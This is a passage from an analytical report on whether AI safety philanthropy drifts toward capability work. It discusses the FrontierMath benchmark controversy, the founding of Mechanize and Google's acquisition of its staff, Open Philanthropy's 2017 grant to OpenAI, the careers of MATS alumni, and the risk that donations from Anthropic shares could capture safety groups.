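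The two scores aren't strictly comparable. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch published a corrected version of the top tier with 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the increase. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the best score in 2025.

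The increase doesn't show that the benchmark sped anything up, because scores on a good test rise when models improve, whether or not the test contributed. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing OpenAI's progress on FrontierMath with its progress on similar problems it had never seen, then making the same comparison for companies that had no access to FrontierMath. A larger gap at OpenAI would suggest that access had helped with these particular problems. Showing that access had made the models more capable in general would take further evidence, such as better results in other subjects.

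The benchmark gave about 14 months of warning between a score of 5% and saturation, which is long enough for a company to prepare safeguards but short for a legislature. The errors also made the warning less reliable. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so its score understates how close it is to mastering the subject.

### Mechanize

Three months after apologising for the FrontierMath contract, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start a company called Mechanize. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the company's aim was to "enable the full automation of the economy". On its website, Mechanize cited the total wages of the world's workers to illustrate the size of the market.

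Mechanize began with software, where a program can check much of the work. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), a report for The Next Web, describes the company's product as a training environment with three parts: a prompt that sets a task, a working codebase, and a grader that judges the result. An AI agent attempts the task many times. The developer's training method then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely, and the agent tries again.

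A benchmark has much the same parts as a training environment. Suppose the task is to fix a fault in a payroll program, and the grader runs the program to check that everyone gets the right pay. An evaluator gives the task to a finished model and records whether it passes, without changing the model. A developer can use the same task and grader thousands of times to train the next model. People who have learned to write good tests at a nonprofit therefore have a skill that AI companies will pay for, and they need little retraining to use it.

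Mechanize also makes its own tests. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes one from May 2026 in which an agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. Mechanize argued that public tests sometimes overstate or understate how well models can program. Epoch could have made the same reasonable case for better evaluation, but Mechanize sells its expertise to the companies whose models it tests.

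Mechanize's investors include Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, also invested. This overlap shows that one person can want the same skills both for measuring AI and for building it, but it doesn't show that Epoch did anything improper.

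### Reactions to the new company

Many people who had supported Epoch's research were dismayed. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' earlier work but expected the company to be a great loss for most people. Fortune reported that social media users were mocking Besiroglu and questioning Epoch's integrity. Others asked whether Mechanize was using benchmarks Epoch had developed, and whether it should have to pay for them.

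A more general question was what an organisation owes its donors when its views change. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter suggested that if donors had given because they expected a cautious organisation, and its leaders had since become less worried about AI, Epoch might have a duty to return unspent money. He compared it to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and keeps spending progressives' money. He also acknowledged the counterargument that donors had paid for forecasts and data and had received them.

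Epoch's official account shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which critics took as approval. Sevilla said that Epoch's staff held varied views and that this helped them work out what would happen. He had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that evidence had made him more sceptical of the risks. On balance, he supported faster development. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about the concentration of power and about people gradually losing influence to AI systems.

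The founders disagreed with their critics about how dangerous AI was. They thought automating work would greatly raise living standards, and people who had followed them knew they doubted the usual arguments about AI risk. Several commenters concluded that nobody had broken a promise. In their view, people had assumed Epoch was a safety organisation because it worked on a subject relevant to safety and took money from safety donors.

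Barnett also argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy, not from what he called "geniuses in a data center". An investor in Mechanize defended the company with the same contrast, saying AI geniuses worried him more than economically useful AI. A critic replied that training environments help build both. The critic's point has looked stronger since Mechanize chose to start with software, because AI companies use coding agents in their own research, and a model that learns to repair a large codebase can also work on the code used to train its successor.

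### The deal with Google

In April 2026, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Dina, who cited Business Insider. Google would hire some of Mechanize's 35 or so employees to evaluate and develop its models, and would get a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, so Mechanize could also sell it to others.

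The deal went through by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. The report gives no final price. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers had also moved there. Guive Assadi became chief executive of the remaining company, which expected to stay in business. The staff who moved work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final adjustment, and Google hopes they will help it catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding.

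A founder of Epoch, which received most of its donations from an AI safety funder, now works for a frontier AI company, less than two years after negotiating access to a benchmark with one of that company's rivals. There is no good way to estimate how much the grants affected the date of Mechanize's founding, its size or its quality. Its founders gained experience and a reputation at Epoch, which must have helped them raise money. But they were able researchers who favoured faster automation, and they might have started a similar company without ever working at a nonprofit.

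Funders also have no agreed way to count the founding of Mechanize against the grants to Epoch. If Epoch had trained three researchers who then joined the safety team at Google DeepMind, a funder would probably have listed this as a success. A consistent funder would record both kinds of move and ask what the people did in their new jobs.

### What Epoch and its funders changed

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. It now lists its clients as well as its donors, though it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. The list covers much of the later work on FrontierMath.

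| Date | Who paid | Work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) | Improvements to FrontierMath, $70,000 |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Audit of FrontierMath's data |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Verifier for *Open Problems* |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | Testing its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath |

Epoch also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. It lists the amounts of most donations but not what companies pay under these contracts, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from AI companies. The list also omits who owns each piece of work and who can see the data, the facts contributors had most wanted to know about FrontierMath. Epoch has committed to disclosing such agreements, and a column for them in the list would make it easier to check that it does.

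It is unclear whether the philanthropic grants funded neglected work. OpenAI owned the original FrontierMath problems and could afford to repair them, so it isn't obvious why a charity should have spent $70,000 on improvements. One possible reason is that readers may trust corrections more if OpenAI didn't pay for them. Schmidt Sciences could give a similar reason for supporting the pilot of *Open Problems*, but OpenAI later paid for the project's verifier, so the project didn't depend on charity alone.

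Epoch has stated its position on capabilities more clearly but has not made it more restrictive. It says that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. It chooses them because their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Like the National Science Foundation's exclusion, this criterion allows capability advances as side effects.

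Several of Epoch's other rules protect its independence. It wants full editorial control over anything it publishes, prefers projects with public results, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. A company that paid too little for a benchmark would in effect be receiving donors' money. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these shares would pay off most in situations where its work is most important, but they also give it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

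Epoch's main donor evidently remained satisfied. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, though it may have decided on the grant before Mechanize was announced. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave another $22.7 million for general support, slightly more than all its earlier general support for Epoch combined. By then it knew about both disputes and Epoch's neutrality. A donor that believes public data reduces risk can reasonably fund a neutral organisation, but can't expect it to turn down work because the results might help AI companies.

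### What two cases can show about a portfolio

Both disputes concern the same organisation and became well known because people were angry, so they can't show how often safety grants help advance capabilities. If two grants in a portfolio of 200 cause a public row, the number that sped up AI might be two, or 60 if most of those went unnoticed. It might also be zero, since neither dispute established that any model improved because of Epoch.

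Epoch's grants from Open Philanthropy in 2025 came to $8.57 million, about 2.4% of the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. But a grant's side effects needn't be proportional to its size. Mechanize had only three founders, and FrontierMath began as 300 questions.

The cases are more useful for improving how reviewers code grants. A reviewer who searched Epoch's papers for models that had become more capable would find none, because Epoch doesn't build models. If either case advanced capabilities, it did so through a contract that gave a company access to a test, or through people who took their skills elsewhere. Reviewers would therefore need to ask each grantee who owns its data, which companies can use it, and where its staff went next. The answers about staff would mean little without a comparison group, such as unsuccessful applicants for the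 same jobs, because many people with these skills end up at AI companies anyway.

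## The charge that safety funding drifts toward capability work

The disputes over FrontierMath and Mechanize added to an older suspicion that money and people meant for AI safety drift toward work that also makes AI more capable. Critics mean different things by this. Some object to safety funders giving money to companies that build frontier models, or to people trained with safety money going to work there. Others think safety research has converged on what those companies want, or that people now call almost anything safety. One of these criticisms could apply to a funder even if the others don't. For instance, if every graduate of a training programme joined OpenAI's alignment team, the programme would have supplied the company with staff without necessarily moving anybody into capability work.

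### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented payment to a frontier company is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art.

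Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk, so a close relationship with OpenAI would be worth more than another research project elsewhere.

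The grant page also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman was an early critic of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and he thought it was Open Philanthropy's public backing for OpenAI as a safety venture.

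In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter said it was a mistake to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. According to the commenter, Sam Altman didn't need the money to avoid a worse deal and was simply inviting Open Philanthropy to take part. This is a good answer to the charge that the $30 million sped up AI, but it supports Hoffman's premise. Some people worried about AI risk may have joined OpenAI partly because a safety funder's director sat on its board, though nobody knows how many.

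The benefits are no easier to establish. The same commenter said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what difference any board member makes. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. No such review appears to be public. If the partnership was supposed to leave lasting habits at OpenAI, the company's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised is evidence against the partnership's success.

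The grant is poor evidence of drift, whatever its effects, because Open Philanthropy chose a frontier company deliberately and published its reasons. The funder also didn't break a rule of its own. In 2020, its head of AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, still considered it an open question whether speeding up AI would make good outcomes more likely. Berger and Oehlsen quote him in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* to show how uncertain the funder was in its early years.

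### Where trained people go

The Coefficient Giving team that funds training, events and career advice gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by one of its grantmakers. The funder acknowledges that some of the people it helps will join AI companies. Berger and Oehlsen list companies, along with nonprofits and government offices, among the places fellows may go on to work. So by the funder's own standard, joining a company isn't a failure in itself, and the judgment depends on which job the person takes.

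MATS, one of the team's biggest grantees, has the best figures, but they conflict. Someone from MATS commented on the post that eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities. Another commenter read MATS's published analysis as showing three in capabilities for every 100 in safety, about a quarter of the first rate. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a total of 446 fellows. If 80% of them work in safety or security, as MATS reports of its alumni, and the eight-to-one ratio also holds, roughly 45 are in capability work. In a separate, rougher count of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, about 4.5% worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

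A 2025 MATS survey doesn't settle the matter. Only 123 alumni responded, and successful alumni were probably more likely to do so. In the results for the newest cohort, 94% were at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a "frontier lab", so the two categories must overlap, but the published table doesn't explain how.

One commenter defended training programmes with a hypothetical example in which a programme adds 500 people each to a pool of 10,000 capability researchers and a pool of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS thought a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capability researchers, but also considered one for every 10 a reasonable guess. If MATS produced eight safety researchers for every capability researcher, its ratio would be 800 or 80 times those thresholds,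 respectively.

The margin is so large that errors in the employment figures hardly matter, but the argument assumes that researchers are typical. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to take extinction risk seriously. If we blame those efforts for the three companies, recruitment may have done more harm than good so far.

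Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts such a broad range of harms must count an equally broad range of benefits, including the existence of a community with a long public record of worrying about AI. The post's author agreed. She thought that without this movement the world would have gained little time and understood the risks less. She also expected recruitment to speed up AI less in future, because so many other people and so much other money had entered the field.

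Habryka was less comfortable with current programmes, thinking some were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. By that test, a safety job at a frontier company is suspect even if the person never works on capabilities. Another participant similarly argued that alignment research that only keeps today's models well behaved could do more for capabilities than for safety in the long run.

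What people would have done otherwise also matters. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, says in the post that he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Career advice and a student group helped bring him into AI safety. They didn't divert him from more independent safety research, though a critic can still say they helped staff AI companies.

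In the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people in or near the field, 60% named a programme it supported among the four biggest influences on their careers. The sample was unrepresentative, since some respondents came through the programmes. But if the programmes do have that much influence, the funder shares responsibility for the careers that went badly as well as the ones that went well.

### Research topics and what companies want

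Berger and Oehlsen justify philanthropic spending by saying companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. Yet the technical work they call valuable includes Constitutional AI, classifiers that catch harmful outputs, and defences against jailbreaks, all of which companies already work on. They say they have funded only some of this work, so their list shows what the funder approves of rather than how it spent its money. Schmidt Sciences, by comparison, left input and output filters out of its 2026 agenda.

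Critics of this emphasis want different things in its place. One wants more theory and thinks a dominant funder gives other donors the impression that it has technical research covered, when its portfolio lacks most non-empirical work. Meanwhile, in this critic's view, the empirical work makes models usable enough to sell without solving the deeper problem. The critic thinks these problems may make the funder's safety grants harmful overall. Another critic wants more political advocacy and blames its absence on the grantmakers' backgrounds, counting four people with an academic outlook for every advocate on their teams.

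The complaint that a favoured field has too many researchers is separate from the charge of drift. An extra interpretability grant may be redundant without speeding up capability work, which is why Hendrycks and Woodside could rate the field as crowded and still recommend it. Interpretability's share of safety papers has also fallen a good deal since 2020, so crowding there is weak evidence of continuing drift.

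Funders' defenders say there are few good proposals outside the popular areas. That may be true, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that funders also have too few people to investigate proposals. Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for longer. If the funder is that short of staff, a lack of grants for theory doesn't show a lack of good theorists, who may just take longer to assess than a team with benchmark results.

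### Stretching the word "safety"

A commenter on *Architects of our own demise*, a forum post calling for an end to AI development, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of benefiting from "lexical confusion". People who fear extinction take "safety" to mean survival, while many safety researchers work on getting today's chatbots to behave properly. The complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't show that the research advances capabilities, since stopping a chatbot from insulting people may do nothing for either survival or capability.

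In the discussion of training programmes, one participant said that when someone names a promising approach, other people apply the name to their own work to attract recruits and investment or to fend off political attacks. A funder that announces a favourite topic will therefore receive more proposals that use the topic's name, whether or not more people are working on it.

The broadest version of the charge applies to all safety research. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that AI will become uncontrollable and that development should stop. A related philosophical argument compares AI developers to a climber who is certain to fall, and safety research to chalk. On this argument, giving the climber chalk is wrong because it would help them climb higher and so fall further.

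The argument is valid if the fall is certain, but not if the chalk might prevent it. Suppose a climber without chalk has a 90% chance of falling 10 metres. Chalk lets the climber reach 20 metres but cuts the chance of falling to 40%. The expected fall is then 9 metres without chalk and 8 metres with it. A funder who believes safety research can prevent a catastrophe will therefore reject the analogy.

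### Personal and financial ties to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were named in the 2017 disclosure along with Karnofsky, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, who married Daniela, left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* treats the marriage as one of many links between the company and effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew.

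Some of these links are institutional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company. When the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* appeared, the trust's members included Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's training and recruitment team.

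The newer worry is about where the money will come from. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion, mostly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. The technology news site TNW cited her estimate and concluded in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny.

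*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) explains how funding could distort safety work without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic's employees share colleagues, sources of information and a stake in the company, and they will probably take advice on giving from people like themselves. Groups whose evaluations fit Anthropic's policies will then tend to attract more donations than groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop. The essay considers a group captured once its funding has weakened its ability to publish findings that threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings yet.

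Capture is a different failure from drift, because a captured evaluator need not do any capability work, but the same donations could cause both. The essay predicts that over the following five years, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. It would be evidence against capture if non-industry sources supplied more than half the money and researchers' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

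Growth rates alone would be hard to interpret, because groups that campaign for limits may grow slowly for other reasons, such as a shortage of experienced managers. It would be better to match these groups with groups that don't campaign for limits but have a similar size and record, then check whether donors with Anthropic shares treat the two kinds differently than other donors do.

Coefficient Giving responds that it supports people who disagree with it and with one another. Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies by groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other found that models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. A member of the funder's governance team has written that its grantees regularly propose policies that almost every frontier company seems to oppose. These examples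 show that the funder tolerates unwelcome conclusions, but not what share of its money goes to people who reach them.

Some critics set a standard that almost no grant could meet. One, who worked at MATS, asked for any sign that Open Philanthropy's plan was something other than helping Anthropic win the race. Someone pointed to its grants to MATS and to Sam Bowman's group at New York University, among others. The critic replied that many MATS scholars go to Anthropic and that Bowman now works there, and insisted on examples that couldn't plausibly be part of such a plan. Almost any published safety research could help Anthropic, so few grants would meet that standard.

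### How drift could happen without bad faith

A portfolio can move toward capability work even if every reviewer is neutral about it. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects, half of which also improve products. Those 50 produce clear numerical results more often, so the funder renews 80% of them each year and only 60% of the others. It replaces the projects it drops with equal numbers of each kind. After one year, 55 of the 100 projects also improve products, and that number gradually approaches 67.

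The effect is stronger if each kind fills vacancies in proportion to its surviving projects, as might happen when grantees train the next applicants. The ratio of the first kind to the second then rises by a third each year, and after five years the first kind has about 81 of the 100 projects. The percentages are invented, but a modest preference for measurable results is enough to change a portfolio even if nobody decides to change it.

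Researchers feel similar pressures. In the MATS survey, 30 people credited the programme with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections, 21 with a reference from a mentor and 32 with research skills. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places. A fellow who wants to work at one of these companies has good reason to choose a project that its staff will understand and admire. Academic researchers need publications, and a paper is easier to publish if its method also improves performance on a familiar benchmark.

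Reviewers add their own bias when they favour subjects they already know, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did in their 2025 list of research areas. This is sensible for a single grant, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal may well fund a bad one. Across a portfolio, though, it favours methods already common at the organisations where reviewers and their advisers have worked.

Better feedback would correct some of these biases, but funders get little of it because the catastrophes they hope to prevent haven't happened. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* points out that funders therefore rely on expert opinion to decide what counts as good safety work, and that many of the experts work at AI companies or at groups in the same network. Applicants learn what those experts like and propose more of it. A reader added that Anthropic also hires people who already share its outlook, so its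 staff may agree with one another before they start work there.

### Telling drift from a deliberate choice

A funder may have considered the overlap with capabilities and judged it acceptable, as Christiano did with RLHF. That funder's portfolio could contain the same grants as one that had drifted, so counting grants can't distinguish the two. The table lists some evidence that could distinguish them.

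| Evidence | What drift would look like | What a deliberate choice would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written when the funder approved the grant | No mention of effects on capabilities | An estimate of those effects and why the benefit is larger |
| Changes in the portfolio | The mix changes while the stated priorities stay the same | The mix changes after the funder revises its priorities |
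| Proposals with equal safety benefits | Reviewers prefer the one with a commercial use, against the funder's policy | Reviewers follow the policy |
| Bad results | The funder renews the grant and finds a new reason | The funder stops when a condition set in advance is met |

A funder could test its reviewers by writing pairs of proposals with the same expected safety benefit, cost and quality, but giving one of each pair an obvious use in products. Each reviewer would see several pairs mixed in with real applications. If reviewers preferred the commercially useful version in 65 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 74%, above the 50% expected if they had no preference. If the funder's policy was to ignore commercial use, this preference would be a source of drift.

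The OpenAI grant looks deliberate by the first row of the table, because Open Philanthropy acknowledged what OpenAI did and explained why it wanted to be involved. The grant did less well on the last row, because Open Philanthropy set questions for the review but didn't specify a result that would rule out renewal. Its 2025 technical call also acknowledged that elicitation methods might increase capabilities, but didn't say how large an increase would be too large.

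In her post making the case for Coefficient Giving's training programmes, a grantmaker there acknowledges some possible harms, such as empowering people who make matters worse. She expects the gain in safety talent to far outweigh any acceleration of AI. But she doesn't say how many alumni could move into capability work before she would change her mind. The break-even ratios suggested by the person from MATS could be a starting point, if the funder published its own figure and checked each year where the alumni had gone.
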